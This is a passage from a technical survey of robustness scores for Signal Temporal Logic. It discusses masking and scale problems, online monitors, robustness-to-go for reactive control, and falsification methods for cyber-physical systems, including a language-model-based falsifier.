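Ferrère and colleagues address this by having the engineer declare which signals are inputs to the system and which are outputs. Their example is a system that must answer every request with a grant within 2 time units. A request or grant occurs when its signal reaches a threshold of 4. In their recording, the request signal exceeds the threshold by 1, but the grant signal stays 3 short of it. The two margins in the implication are −1 and −3, so the min-max score is −1. This score measures how far the request signal would have to drop for no grant to be required, so it is a poor measure of the system's failure, which was that the grant signal fell 3 short.

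Interface-aware STL replaces the single score with two. Both scores use the usual minima and maxima and differ only in the values assigned to predicates.

- Output robustness keeps the margins of predicates that involve outputs. It gives every other predicate plus infinity if it holds and minus infinity if it fails, which treats its truth as fixed.
- Input vacuity keeps the margins of predicates that involve only inputs. It gives every other predicate the value 0.

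In the request example, the trigger holds, so its negation gets minus infinity and the output robustness is −3. The input vacuity is the larger of −1 and 0, which is 0, so the input tested the system. In a second recording, the request signal never rises above 2. The negated trigger holds throughout, so the output robustness is plus infinity. The input vacuity is 2, the amount by which the requests fell short. The table lists the four ordinary combinations, where k is a positive number.

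| Output robustness | Input vacuity | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| +∞ | k | holds vacuously, whatever the output |
| k | 0 | holds because of the output |
| −k | 0 | fails because of the output |
| −∞ | −k | fails whatever the output |

The two scores also give separate guarantees. If the input stays fixed, changing the predicate values by less than the size of the output robustness cannot change the verdict. If the input vacuity is 2, any input change that moves the predicate values by less than 2 leaves the requirement vacuously true.

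A test on a simulated engine shows how a single score can mislead. From 10 seconds onwards, whenever the accelerator pedal moves by more than 10 degrees in 0.1 seconds, the ratio of air to fuel must stay within 1% of 14.7, or 0.147, for the next 2 seconds. In one run the pedal moved by only 9.95 degrees, so the requirement never applied. The ratio peaked at 14.767, which left a margin of 0.08. The min-max score was also 0.08, which could be mistaken for a narrow pass by the fuel controller. The output robustness was infinite and the input vacuity was 0.05. This vacuous pass scored low because the pedal almost reached the trigger and the ratio was also fairly close to its limit.

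The same engine shows the scale problem. Ferrère and colleagues restated the pedal angle in revolutions, which reduced the threshold from 10 to 10/360, or about 0.028. In a run whose pedal step triggered the requirement, the min-max score had come from the air-fuel ratio. After the change, the score was 0.028 whatever the size of the step, because it came from the times when the pedal was at rest and the trigger's margin equaled its threshold. Output robustness does not depend on the size of the pedal's margin, so the change of unit did not affect it.

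Declaring inputs and outputs does not help with every formula. In the requirement on engine speed and road speed, both quantities are outputs of the car, and the inputs are the throttle and the brake. The robot's position and battery are not a request and a response either. For such cases, Ferrère and colleagues offer a more general definition, relative robustness, which lets the user choose which signals to measure and which to hold fixed. If engine speed is fixed and road speed is measured, the stationary car at 3990 rpm scores plus infinity and the car at 60 km/h scores 40. A drive that contains both scores 40, whether engine speed is in rpm or rph.

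The drawback of this choice is that a stationary car at 3999 rpm also scores plus infinity, although a gain of slightly more than 1 rpm would make it violate the requirement. Relative robustness measures the quality of the response, but not how close an untested situation came to failure. The ordinary score, with deliberately chosen units, is still the right one for measuring tolerance to disturbances of every signal.

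Ferrère and colleagues also provide a diagnostic that returns the signal and time that produced a score, or all of them when several tie. It works for the ordinary score too, so an engineer can at least see which part of the formula hid the others. In the request example, the diagnostic traces the ordinary score to the request signal and the output robustness to the grant signal at a different time.

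### What normalisation changes

The usual advice for the scale problem is to make the margins dimensionless before comparing them. *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* suggests normalising with known operating bounds, and Mehdipour and colleagues call normalisation essential in practice. Suppose the engine speed ranges from 0 to 4800 rpm and the road speed from 0 to 120 km/h, and each margin is divided by the width of its range. The stationary car at 3990 rpm scores 10/4800, or 0.002, and the car at 60 km/h scores 40/120, or 0.33. The first score is still 0.002 in rph (600/288,000), so the unit no longer matters.

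The guarantee also becomes easier to interpret. When each predicate compares one signal with a fixed threshold, a normalised score of 0.1 means that every signal can shift by any amount less than a tenth of its own range without changing the verdict. However, the score now depends on the chosen ranges. If the engineer enters an engine range ten times too wide, the engine's margins shrink tenfold, much as they would with a different unit.

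Not every rescaling removes the dependence on units. *Learning Model Checking and the Kernel Trick for Signal Temporal Logic* (2022) applies the hyperbolic tangent, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, to each margin to stop extreme values from disrupting a learning algorithm. It leaves minimum and maximum as they are. For signals that stay between −3 and 3, the conditions "at least 10" and "at least ten million" can never be met, but their raw margins differ enormously. The hyperbolic tangent makes them almost equal. It cannot solve the scale problem, though, because it is an increasing function and symmetric about zero. The final score is therefore always the hyperbolic tangent of the ordinary score, so the same part sets it and the signals rank in the same order.

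Dividing by ranges changes the ranking. A stationary car at 3900 rpm has a raw score of 100 and the car at 60 km/h has 40, but their normalised scores are 0.02 and 0.33. This reversal is probably what an engineer wants. Peltomäki and Porres (2025) acknowledge the same effect in their own scaled score in *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models*. They write that a signal with a lower scaled score is proportionally closer to violating the requirement, but not necessarily closer in absolute terms.

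The method first computes the ordinary score and finds the part of the formula that supplied it. It then divides the score by the largest value that part can reach, and sets negative scores to 0. The paper's example is the requirement "the speed stays below 50 for 10 seconds, or the engine exceeds 2700 rpm at some moment within 30 seconds". The speed peaks at 5 and the engine at 1000 rpm, so the margins are 45 and −1700, and the raw score is 45. Dividing it by 2100, the largest margin either part can reach, gives 0.02, which makes a safe signal look close to failure. The speed margin cannot exceed 50, so the method gives 45/50, or 0.9.

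The order of scaling and taking the maximum matters. Suppose the speed is the same but the engine reaches 2800 rpm, so that both alternatives hold, with margins of 45 and 100. The maximum of the raw margins is the engine's 100, and dividing by 2100 gives 0.05. The score has dropped from 0.9 even though the engine margin improved and the speed margin stayed the same. If engine speed were measured in thousands of rpm, its margin would be 0.1, the maximum would be the speed's 45, and the score would be 0.9 again. Peltomäki and Porres thus correct the size of the score, but the raw units still determine which margin it comes from. Scaling each margin before taking the maximum avoids this and gives 0.9 in both cases.

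Even when the margins are scaled first, one part still determines the score. The robot at position 6 has a normalised position margin of 0.1, and its normalised battery margin reaches the same value at level 40. The score is 0.1 at every battery level from 40 to 100. Without scaling, it was 1 at every level from 31 to 100. The detector confidences in the LogSTOP example were on a common scale from the start and still tied.

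The operator has to change for the battery to affect the score at every level. With the AGM score, the robot at position 6 scores 0.05 at battery level 31, 0.28 at 80 and 0.37 at 100. A high battery level can then make up for a poor position, as good samples could make up for a bad one in a time window. A robot at position 5.01 with a full battery scores 0.30, higher than the robot at position 6 with its battery at 80, although the slightest push backwards would make the first robot fail.

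Normalisation does not make vacuous satisfaction visible either. The car that idles at 1000 rpm has a normalised score of 3000/4800, or 0.63, still almost twice the 0.33 of the car that met the requirement at 60 km/h.

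## Scores already fixed by a past instant

Engineers also score signals that are still running, for example to warn a driver or to let a robot choose its next move. Part of the time window then lies in the past, where nothing can change. The smallest of a set of margins is the smaller of the minima of any two halves, so the score of "always" splits at the present instant:

score = min( smallest margin so far, smallest margin still to come )

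Suppose a car must keep its speed at or below 120 for 20 seconds, and at 4 seconds it reaches 119.6, leaving a margin of 0.4. The table gives the final score for different ways of driving the remaining 16 seconds. The last column gives the score if the car reaches 125 at 4 seconds instead.

| Highest speed still to come | Smallest margin still to come | Final score after touching 119.6 | Final score after touching 125 |
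|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 40 | 0.4 | −5 |
| 115 | 5 | 0.4 | −5 |
| 119.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −5 |
| 119.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −5 |
| 122 | −2 | −2 | −5 |
| 128 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

After the near miss, every future with a margin of at least 0.4 gets the same score. After the violation, the score can change only if a worse violation lowers it.

For "eventually", the past sets a lower bound on the score instead of an upper bound. Once a car has reached 105 against a target of 100, its score cannot fall below 5, however slowly it drives afterwards. A poor start does not limit the final score, because a car that has only reached 98 can still reach 100 before the deadline.

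Past samples do not always affect the score. *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues, 2015) shows that the running score of "always, eventually A", with no time limits and a single predicate A, is the margin of the latest sample. Every inner window runs to the end of the recording, so it includes that sample and its score is at least that sample's margin. The last inner window contains only that sample, so the minimum over all the windows equals its margin.

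### The range of scores still possible

Deshmukh and colleagues describe an unfinished signal by an interval from the lowest to the highest score that any continuation could produce. For each missing sample, their recursion uses the lowest and highest margins that the predicate can take. If the car's speed always lies between 0 and 200, its margin lies between −80 and 120. After the near miss the interval is −80 to 0.4, and after the violation it is −80 to −5. As the recording grows, the upper end never rises and the lower end never falls. A negative upper end means the signal has already violated the requirement, and a positive lower end means the signal is certain to satisfy it. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) applies the method to unfinished episodes in reinforcement learning.

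A frozen score is right when the question is whether the whole run complied. If a car must stay at or below 120 for 20 seconds and exceeds 120 at 4 seconds, it has violated the requirement however it is driven afterwards. Han, Li and Yin (2025) seek the same kind of verdict in *Model Predictive Online Monitoring of Dynamical Systems for Nested Signal Temporal Logic*, with a monitor that raises an alarm once a violation has happened or become inevitable.

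Stopping a simulation once its verdict is settled also saves computing time. Deshmukh and colleagues tested their monitor on a model of a diesel engine's air system that takes about 5 seconds to simulate 1 second of operation. For one limit on overshoot, the monitor stopped 801 of 1,000 simulations early, which cut the total time from 33.4 hours to 26.2. With a setting that allowed no early stops, monitoring added less than 0.2% to the running time. On a system that grades students' robot programs, early stopping saved up to 24% of the time.

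Stopping a run when its score first turns negative doesn't change the verdict, but it can understate how severe the failure is. A run stopped at −0.1 might have gone on to reach −8. The score at stopping is only an upper limit on the final score, so an engineer shouldn't use it to rank failures.

### What a running monitor hides

A frozen score is a poor guide to the system's current behavior. *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a vehicle whose speed must stay below 10 for 100 time units. The speed passes 10 at time 20 and peaks at 15 at time 30, when the upper end of the interval reaches −5. It stays at −5 for the rest of the run, even though the speed drops back below the limit at time 35 and exceeds it again from 40 to 45.

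Zhang and colleagues distinguish two effects. In evolution masking, the monitor does not show how the system changes, such as the easing of the violation after time 30. Violation masking is the special case in which the first violation hides later ones, such as the one from time 40 to 45. Both effects hide behavior over time, so they can occur even in a requirement with a single predicate.

An earlier remedy, from *Online Reset for Signal Temporal Logic Monitoring* by Arcaini, Zhang and Xie, restarts the monitor. It detects when a violation ends and moves the evaluation past it, so that the monitor can report the next one. This removes violation masking. Between restarts, the score still stays at the lowest value it has reached, so the driver would see both violations but not the first one easing.

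Zhang and colleagues replace the running score with a causation distance, which measures how far the signal's present value is from making the present instant a cause of violation. They compute it at every instant with a recursion of its own:

- A predicate evaluated at the present instant contributes its margin. A predicate evaluated at any other instant contributes the largest margin it can take, which in effect removes it from a minimum.
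- "And" takes the smaller of its parts' distances, and "always" takes the smallest distance in its window.
- "Or" needs more care, because an instant can make it fail only if the other alternative fails too. The monitor takes the larger of one part's distance and the upper end of the other part's interval, repeats this with the parts swapped, and keeps the smaller result.
- "Eventually" takes the larger of the smallest distance in its window and the upper end of its own interval.
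- "Not" reverses the sign of a matching distance, which measures how far the instant is from being a cause of satisfaction.

For the speed limit, the causation distance depends only on the present sample and equals 10 minus the current speed. It is −5 at time 30, returns to 0 at 35 and turns negative again between 40 and 45.

The second example shows the rule for "or". Whenever the speed exceeds 10, the car's acceleration must turn negative within 5 time units. At time 30 the monitor looks back to time 25, when the speed was 13. The calculation uses three numbers.

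- The margin of "speed at most 10" at time 25 was −3.
- The acceleration never fell below 3 between times 25 and 30, so the best margin for slowing down was −3.
- The acceleration at time 30 is 5, so the present margin is −5.

The largest of them, −3, is the causation distance. At time 35, when the car is slowing down, the distance is 5, although the upper end of the ordinary interval can no longer rise above −3. Calculating the causation distance still involves comparing a speed with an acceleration, so it does not remove the scale problem.

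Zhang and colleagues prove that the ordinary interval can be recovered from the causation distances. Its upper end is the smallest causation distance so far, and its lower end is the largest of the matching distances for satisfaction. An engineer can therefore use the same computation to display the present state and keep the compliance record.

The experiments compared the monitors on a model of a car engine's fuel control and a model of an automatic transmission, with ten random input signals for each requirement. In one plotted run, the deviation of the air-fuel ratio had to stay below 0.1 from 10 to 50 seconds. The ordinary monitor showed the first violation just after 15 seconds and then stayed constant, so it missed the recovery at around 17 seconds and four more violations. The monitor with restarts found all the violations but gave each the same value of about −0.4, and stayed just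 above zero between them. The causation distance followed the size of the deviation throughout.

The table gives the average monitoring time per run, in milliseconds.

| Requirement | Ordinary interval | With restarts | Causation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The air-fuel deviation always stays below 0.1 | 14.6 | 8.8 | 15.1 |
| The deviation always returns below 0.08 within 1.5 seconds | 26.8 | 20.2 | 27.4 |
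| Whenever the deviation exceeds 0.08, it drops below 0.08 within 2 seconds | 42.0 | 45.5 | 81.0 |
| Whenever the speed exceeds 50, the engine is below 3000 rpm at some moment 1 to 3 seconds later | 16.7 | 24.0 | 31.2 |

The causation distance took up to about twice as long to compute as the ordinary interval, but each run took about a second in total, so the extra time was at most 4%. The evidence for the gain in information is more limited. It consists of plotted examples, and Zhang and colleagues did not test whether engineers or drivers make better decisions with the new monitor.

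### A controller that replans at each step

The causation distance describes the present, but a robot also has to compare possible futures. In model predictive control, a robot plans the rest of its task, carries out the first step, observes the result and plans again. If it maximises the min-max score of the whole run, a past near miss under "always" caps the score of every new plan. A plan that keeps well clear of danger then scores no higher than one that only matches the near miss.

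Ilyes, Brudermüller and colleagues (2026), in *Ro-To-Go! Robust Reactive Control with Signal Temporal Logic*, give an example in a workspace 5 metres square. A robot must avoid two obstacles and a human for 20 seconds and be in a goal region at some moment between 15 and 20 seconds. It starts at the mouth of a gap 0.2 metres wide, so no plan can have a min-max score above 0.1. A plan chosen by that score came within 0.13 metres of the human, while one chosen by their new score, robustness-to-go, stayed at least 0.79 metres away.

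Robustness-to-go changes the values of predicates but keeps the minima and maxima that combine them. A predicate evaluated after the present instant keeps its ordinary margin. One evaluated at or before that instant gets plus infinity if it held and minus infinity if it failed. When interface-aware STL computes output robustness, it treats input signals the way robustness-to-go treats the past. The car that touched 119.6 now scores 40 if its later speed peaks at 80 and 5 if it peaks at 115, so the two plans no longer tie. Ilyes and colleagues prove that a signal satisfies the formula exactly when its robustness-to-go is positive.

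The definition still covers the whole signal, but a controller doesn't have to store it. Formula progression, an existing technique for temporal logic, rewrites a requirement after each observation into a requirement on the rest of the signal. For example, if the car must stay at or below 120 for 20 seconds and the time step is 0.1 seconds, a sample at 119.6 changes the requirement to "true, and always at most 120 for the next 19.9 seconds". A sample at 125 changes it to "false, and …", which is false. An "eventually" requirement becomes "true" once it is met. Until then, each step reduces the time left to meet it by 0.1 seconds.

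Ilyes and colleagues prove that the ordinary min-max score of the rewritten formula, evaluated from the next sample, equals the robustness-to-go of the original formula. The controller can therefore discard old samples and use existing software for min-max scores. The number of samples left to process also falls with each step.

The simulated robot replanned every 0.1 seconds using one of three scores: min-max, robustness-to-go or AGM robustness, which averages over the run. The "reach and avoid" task includes the human. In the "stay inside" task, the robot must remain within 1.5 metres of a moving point for 20 seconds. The human or the point moved at random at every step, while the planner assumed it would stand still. Each combination of task and score had 50 runs. The scores and path lengths in the table are averages over successful runs.

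| Task | Score that the robot maximised | Successful runs | Min-max score | Path length (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stay inside | min-max | 80% | 0.238 | 5.1 |
| stay inside | robustness-to-go | 96% | 0.354 | 5.7 |
| stay inside | AGM | 98% | 0.369 | 6.9 |
| reach and avoid | min-max | 68% | 0.077 | 6.0 |
| reach and avoid | robustness-to-go | 74% | 0.069 | 7.2 |
| reach and avoid | AGM | 72% | 0.046 | 7.6 |

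On the "stay inside" task, robustness-to-go succeeded in eight more runs out of 50 than min-max, a gap unlikely to arise by chance. AGM robustness did about as well but took a longer path. On the "reach and avoid" task, the three scores differed by at most three runs, too few to rank them. The average closest distance to the human was 0.24 metres with min-max and 0.27 with robustness-to-go, but it varied too much between runs for this difference to be informative.

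In the plotted paths, the robot using AGM robustness passed much closer to the walls near the start, because good margins later in the run made up for the poor one. With robustness-to-go, it entered the goal region and left again. The "eventually" had already succeeded, so remaining in the goal could not improve the score. Ilyes and colleagues defend this behavior by arguing that no disturbance can undo a past success. An engineer who wants the robot to stay has to write that into the formula. They also suggest combining AGM robustness with formula progression, but did not test it.

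The new score removes the effect of past near misses under "always", but it cannot rank plans after a violation. Once the car has touched 125, every plan has a robustness-to-go of minus infinity, including the one that peaks at 128, which the min-max score at least ranks below the others. The simulations ended at the first violation, so they did not test this case. A controller that must carry on could score the same speed limit over only the remaining 16 seconds, much as the restarted monitor does. A plan that peaks at 80 would then score 40 and one that peaks at 128 would score −8, while the run would still count as a failure under the original formula.

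## Effects on the search for counterexamples

Engineers also use the score for falsification, the search for an initial state and an input signal that make a simulated system violate its requirement. Because the min-max score is sound, any input with a negative score is a counterexample. The tester can therefore treat the search as a minimisation problem, varying the input to lower the score.

An optimiser needs a finite list of numbers to vary. To test whether the car stays at or below 120 for 20 seconds, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues describe the throttle by seven values and the brake by three, spaced evenly over a 50-second drive, and interpolate between them. Each candidate drive is a point in a ten-dimensional box. The simulator runs the drive, a monitor computes the score, and the optimiser chooses another point to try.

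CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) is a common optimiser. It draws a group of candidates from a Gaussian distribution, keeps those with the best scores, and shifts and reshapes the distribution to fit them before the next draw. It uses only inputs and scores, so it can treat the simulator as a black box. Simulations of complex systems are slow, so researchers usually compare methods by how many simulations each needs.

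### Where the worst instant is the right target

A tester needs to find only one instant above 120 km/h to show a violation of the speed limit. A car that drives at 110 km/h for all 20 seconds has an average margin of 10 km/h, while one that cruises at 60 km/h and briefly reaches 119 km/h has an average margin of almost 60 km/h. However, the second car would break the limit if its top speed rose by slightly more than 1 km/h. The min-max score ranks the second drive as closer to a violation, as the search requires.

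The near miss from the opening example, with a score of 0.42, had its first three throttle values at 100 and the other four at 0. The counterexample, with a score of −0.21, had all seven at 100. In both drives the car was fastest at the end of the window, so both have a critical time of 20 seconds. The third throttle value applies at 16.7 seconds and the fourth at 25, so in the near miss the throttle was already closing just before the critical time. The obvious change is to raise the fourth value, but an optimiser that receives only the score has to find this by trial.

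Masking can make a search use up its simulations without finding a counterexample that exists. Optimisers such as CMA-ES approach the minimum gradually and rely on small improvements in the input to lower the score, but masking can prevent those improvements from affecting it. A perfect optimiser would still find the counterexample because the score is sound, so its lowest possible value is negative whenever a counterexample exists, except in the borderline case where it is exactly zero.

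### When the smallest margin cannot become negative

Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019) tested a requirement that the car stay below 135 km/h and 4780 rpm for 30 seconds. Breaking either limit violates the requirement, but the engine in this model never reaches 4780 rpm. A search that targets the smaller margin can therefore end up reducing the rpm margin, which never reaches zero.

Suppose a drive peaks at 125 km/h and 4700 rpm, with margins of 10 km/h and 80 rpm. The score is the smaller number, 10, so the optimiser searches for higher vehicle speeds. Multiplying the vehicle speed and its limit by ten brings the two quantities to a similar scale, but it also raises the speed margin to 100, so the score becomes the engine margin of 80. A drive that reaches 127 km/h at the same engine speed still scores 80, although it is closer to a counterexample. The optimiser now searches for higher engine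 speeds, but it cannot break the engine limit.

Zhang and colleagues tested this requirement with Breach, an established falsification tool, using five speed limits and 30 trials for each. Breach found a counterexample in an average of 11.2 of 30 trials in the original units, but in only 0.4 after the multiplication by ten. Bringing margins to a common scale, the usual advice for the scale problem, can therefore make a search worse. Dividing the speed by 100 raised the average to 29.6, because the speed margin was then almost always the smaller one. A tester would have to know which limit the car can break before choosing units this way.

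A requirement with "or" is violated only when both parts fail at the same instant. In the earlier requirement that the car be faster than 20 km/h whenever the engine exceeds 4000 rpm, slowing below 20 km/h at 3000 rpm produces one of the two failures needed, but it does not lower the score.

The way an engineer writes the requirement can have a similar effect. Lidén Eddeland, Claessen and colleagues (2020), in *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans*, translate requirements drawn as block diagrams into STL. One of their examples has a speed limit of 50 in third gear or lower and 200 otherwise. It has two logically equivalent forms:

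- (the gear is at most 3 and the speed is below 50) or (the gear is above 3 and the speed is below 200)
- (if the gear is at most 3, the speed is below 50) and (if the gear is above 3, the speed is below 200)

They point out that such pairs can have different scores. In second gear at 40 km/h, the gear condition has a margin of 1 and the speed condition a margin of 10, so the first form scores 1 and the second scores 10. At 48 km/h, the first form still scores 1, but the second scores 2. If an optimiser uses the first form, accelerating doesn't lower the score until the car passes 49 km/h.

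Lidén Eddeland and colleagues also tried an additive score in place of the minimum and maximum. Which score worked better depended on the model and the requirement.

### Working on one part at a time

Zhang and colleagues avoid comparing the margins of different parts by treating the choice of which part to falsify as a multi-armed bandit problem. In that problem, a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and has to divide the plays between the machine that has paid best so far and others that may turn out to be better. Here each part of the formula is a machine, and a play is an attempt to falsify that part.

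1. Choose a part. In the more successful version, the rule adds a bonus of c√(2 ln(k − 1)/N) to each part's average reward and takes the part with the highest total. Here k is the number of the attempt, N is the number of earlier attempts on that part, and c is a constant. The bonus grows for a part that the search has neglected.
2. Run the optimiser on that part alone, using only the earlier results for the same part.
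3. Stop if the part's score is negative. Otherwise, update its reward and start again.

The reward is the hill-climbing gain, which is the part's highest score so far minus its latest score, divided by the highest score. A drop from 100 to 25 gives a gain of 0.75, and a drop from 4000 to 3900 gives 0.025. Changing the unit from rpm to revolutions per hour multiplies both scores by 60, so the gain stays the same.

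The gain does not fall when a part stops improving. If the engine margin drops from 2000 to 80 and stays there, its gain remains 0.96, which is higher than the 0.83 for a speed margin that has dropped from 60 to 10. The method then depends on the bonus to return the search to the speed limit.

When "and" joins the two parts of a requirement, violating either part violates the whole, so the method alternates between two separate searches. When "or" joins them, the method scores the chosen part only at instants where the other part already fails. In the requirement on road speed and engine speed, this means taking the smallest road-speed margin among the instants when the engine is above 4000 rpm. A negative result is a counterexample, because both parts fail at that instant. If the engine never exceeds 4000 rpm, no instants remain and the drive gives the search no guidance. Zhang and colleagues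 therefore assume that each part is easy to violate on its own.

The table compares the two searches when the speed changes scale. Each figure is the number of successes in 30 trials, averaged over five versions of the requirement.

| Requirement, for 30 seconds | Speed multiplied by | Breach | Bandit method |
|---|---|---|---|
| speed below a limit and engine below 4780 rpm | 1/100 | 29.6 | 29.4 |
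| | 1 | 11.2 | 28.0 |
| | 10 | 0.4 | 27.6 |
| | 1000 | 0.2 | 28.0 |
| in third gear, speed above a limit | 1/100 | 30.0 | 29.4 |
| | 1 | 20.2 | 29.2 |
| | 10 | 15.4 | 28.2 |
| | 1000 | 19.8 | 29.4 |

The bandit method gives almost the same result in every unit, while Breach matches it only when the speed is scaled down. On a requirement for an engine's air-fuel ratio, the bandit method was also steady, but it succeeded in only 15 to 18 of 30 trials. Breach's count was 14.4 in the original units and 4.8 after a thousandfold increase in the scale of the deviation. Masking explains this drop, but the requirement was already hard for another reason.

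Zhang and colleagues also tested 60 requirements in their original units, divided into 11 groups, and the bandit method had a higher average success rate than Breach in every group. They used a 2019 version of Breach, so these results are better evidence about the effect of units than about the strength of current tools.

### Formulas with more parts

The bandit method covers formulas of the form "always (A and B)" and "always (A or B)". ForeSee, a later tool that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues describe, extends the idea to longer formulas. It uses the numerical margins of a selected sequence of subformulas and treats the others as true or false. This resembles relative robustness, which measures some signals and holds the rest fixed, except that ForeSee chooses what to measure during the search. It does so with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples the branches of a tree and gradually concentrates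 on the promising ones. The tree is the structure of the formula, and a numerical optimiser works at its leaves.

Other methods deal with several requirements on the same system. *Falsification of Multiple Requirements for Cyber-Physical Systems Using Online Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022) combines bandits with neural networks that generate test inputs. It reports that this works better than training a single network on the whole conjunction.

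Conjunctive Bayesian optimisation (Chotaliya, Khandait and Pedrielli, 2026) also tries to falsify all of a model's requirements together. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses its predictions and their uncertainty to choose the next input. According to Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, the conjunctive version exploits dependencies between the requirements. For example, one full-throttle drive gives information about both a speed limit and an engine limit, whereas the minimum would keep only one of the two margins. With a single requirement, the method reduces to ordinary Bayesian optimisation.

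### Ranking candidates instead of comparing margins

A tester may also want an input that satisfies a requirement, which is the same problem as falsifying its negation. Sato, Waga and Hasuo (2020), in *Constrained Optimization for Hybrid System Falsification and Application to Conjunctive Synthesis*, use the example of running in a new car. Within 30 seconds the car must reach third gear, while the engine stays at or below 2400 rpm and the speed at or below 60. All three parts must hold, so the search maximises the smallest of three margins. They compare three drives:

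| Drive | Engine margin | Speed margin | Gear margin | Min-max score | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| throttle closed, brake fully on | 1400 | 59.9 | −2 | −2 | 7 |
| moderate throttle, no brake | −9 | 2 | 1 | −9 | 5 |
| a third drive | −180 | 2 | −1 | −180 | 8 |

The min-max score ranks first the car with its brake on, because 2 is less than 9, even though the moderate drive reaches third gear and exceeds the engine limit by only 9 rpm.

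Sato and colleagues choose one part as the objective, here the engine limit, and turn the other parts into constraints. They rank each candidate on the objective, on how badly it violates each constraint, and on how many constraints it violates. The best candidate has the lowest sum of ranks. The moderate drive is second on the objective and first on everything else, which gives 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 5. If no candidate in the group meets all the constraints, the method leaves out the objective rank. Ranks have no units, and the method ignores any surplus on a constraint, so a very slow car gains nothing from its speed margin of 59.9.

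Sato and colleagues later repeated the search with each part in turn as the objective, running 60 trials for each setting. The table gives the number of successes as the engine limit becomes stricter.

| Engine limit | Breach | Constrained method, best objective | Constrained method, worst objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2500 rpm | 58 | 60 | 60 |
| 2400 rpm | 18 | 55 | 28 |
| 2300 rpm | 0 | 37 | 0 |

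The gain depends on the choice of objective. In the original 20-trial experiments, the engine limit was the best objective at 2400 and 2300 rpm, and the gear condition was the worst. The researchers advise choosing the part that looks hardest to satisfy, which requires some knowledge of the system. They describe even the worst choice as comparable to Breach or better, but on a requirement with two conditions on speed and no difference in units, it succeeded 43 times and Breach 51 times.

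### Putting the critical time in a prompt

All of these methods change what the optimiser minimises. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues keep the min-max score but give the optimiser more information. Their tool, LLM-Falsifier, uses a large language model as the optimiser. Its prompt lists up to ten recent drives with their scores, and the model proposes the next drive.

The experiment compared four prompts, each adding to the previous one, to find out which information helps. The first contains only numbers. The second adds the formula and signal names, the third adds output samples, and the fourth adds the critical time and the output values at that time. The model, gpt-5-nano with low reasoning effort, had ten runs per requirement, with at most 100 simulations per run. Each table cell shows the number of successful runs, followed by the mean number of simulations in those runs.

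| Prompt | AT1 | AT6a | AT6b | CC4 | CC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 9 (25.2) | 7 (42.6) | 5 (60.2) | 0 | 10 (12.0) |
| Formula and names added | 10 (1.4) | 9 (33.9) | 9 (50.7) | 3 (32.0) | 5 (59.0) |
| Output samples added | 10 (1.4) | 10 (15.3) | 10 (14.2) | 3 (50.0) | 4 (49.5) |
| Critical time added | 10 (1.2) | 10 (9.7) | 10 (9.3) | 0 | 7 (29.0) |

AT1 requires the speed to stay below 120 for 20 seconds. The critical time made little difference for this requirement, because a counterexample can be guessed from the names "throttle" and "speed".

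AT6a requires that if the engine stays at or below 3000 rpm for 30 seconds, the road speed stays at or below 35 for the first 4. Its score is the larger of the peak engine speed minus 3000 and 35 minus the top road speed in those 4 seconds. A full-throttle drive that peaks at 4500 rpm scores 1500, whatever its road speed. When the prompt includes the critical time and the engine speed at that time, the model has enough information to work out that the engine speed set the score. This may be why the mean number of simulations fell from 15.3 to 9.7. AT6b also combines a speed limit with an assumption about engine speed, and its mean fell from 14.2 to 9.3.

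Adding the critical time did not help on every requirement. On CC4, from the Chasing Cars benchmark, successes fell from three runs in ten to none. If the addition had no effect, all three successes would fall in the same group of ten runs about one time in five, so this is weak evidence of harm. A larger model, gpt-5-mini with high reasoning effort, succeeded in five of ten runs with the same prompt. On CC5, the prompt with only numbers did best, and adding the critical time recovered part of what the earlier additions had lost.

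The critical time alone is also a weaker guide for the search when the requirement contains "eventually", because a counterexample must then violate the condition throughout a window. Suppose a car has to reach a speed of 100 at some moment in the first 10 seconds, and its speed peaks at 105 at 4 seconds and at 104 at 8 seconds. Slowing the car at 4 seconds, the critical time, lowers the score from 5 to 4. Lowering the score further requires slowing the car at 8 seconds too.

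### How the methods compare

ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools, allows each falsification tool ten runs per requirement and up to 1,500 simulations per run. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) contains the 2025 results. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues compared LLM-Falsifier with those results on 21 requirements, ranking tools first by number of successful runs and then by mean number of simulations.

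Among the 2025 entrants, FReaK had the best result on 20 of the 21. ForeSee and conjunctive Bayesian optimisation also competed but came first on none. FReaK learns an approximate linear model of the system from simulations, computes which states that model can reach, and uses an exact solver to find the trajectory with the lowest score. FReaK still minimises a robustness score, but it does not depend on small steps that each lower the score, so masking probably hinders it less than it hinders CMA-ES.

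With gpt-5-mini and a limit of 100 simulations, LLM-Falsifier ranked first on 14 requirements, including two ties. On six of them, its first proposal was a counterexample in all ten runs. The model made that proposal before any score existed, so these results are not evidence that a language model searches well with the min-max score. The benchmarks are also public and may have been in the model's training data. On AT6a and AT6b, the search did use scores and needed an average of 3.3 and 4.7 simulations, compared with 7.4 and 6.2 for FReaK.

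A search that uses fewer simulations is not always faster. On the car benchmarks, each iteration with gpt-5-mini took about 82 seconds. The rankings above describe the tools of 2025, as *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) now covers a newer edition of the competition.

### Plateaus

LLM-Falsifier found no counterexample to AT51 with any model. For AT54, it found one in only one of ten runs with the open-source model gpt-oss-20b, and none with gpt-5-nano or gpt-5-mini. Both requirements concern gear changes. The gear takes only whole-number values, and Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues report that the score stays at fixed levels such as 0.5. Small changes to the throttle or brake usually leave the score unchanged.

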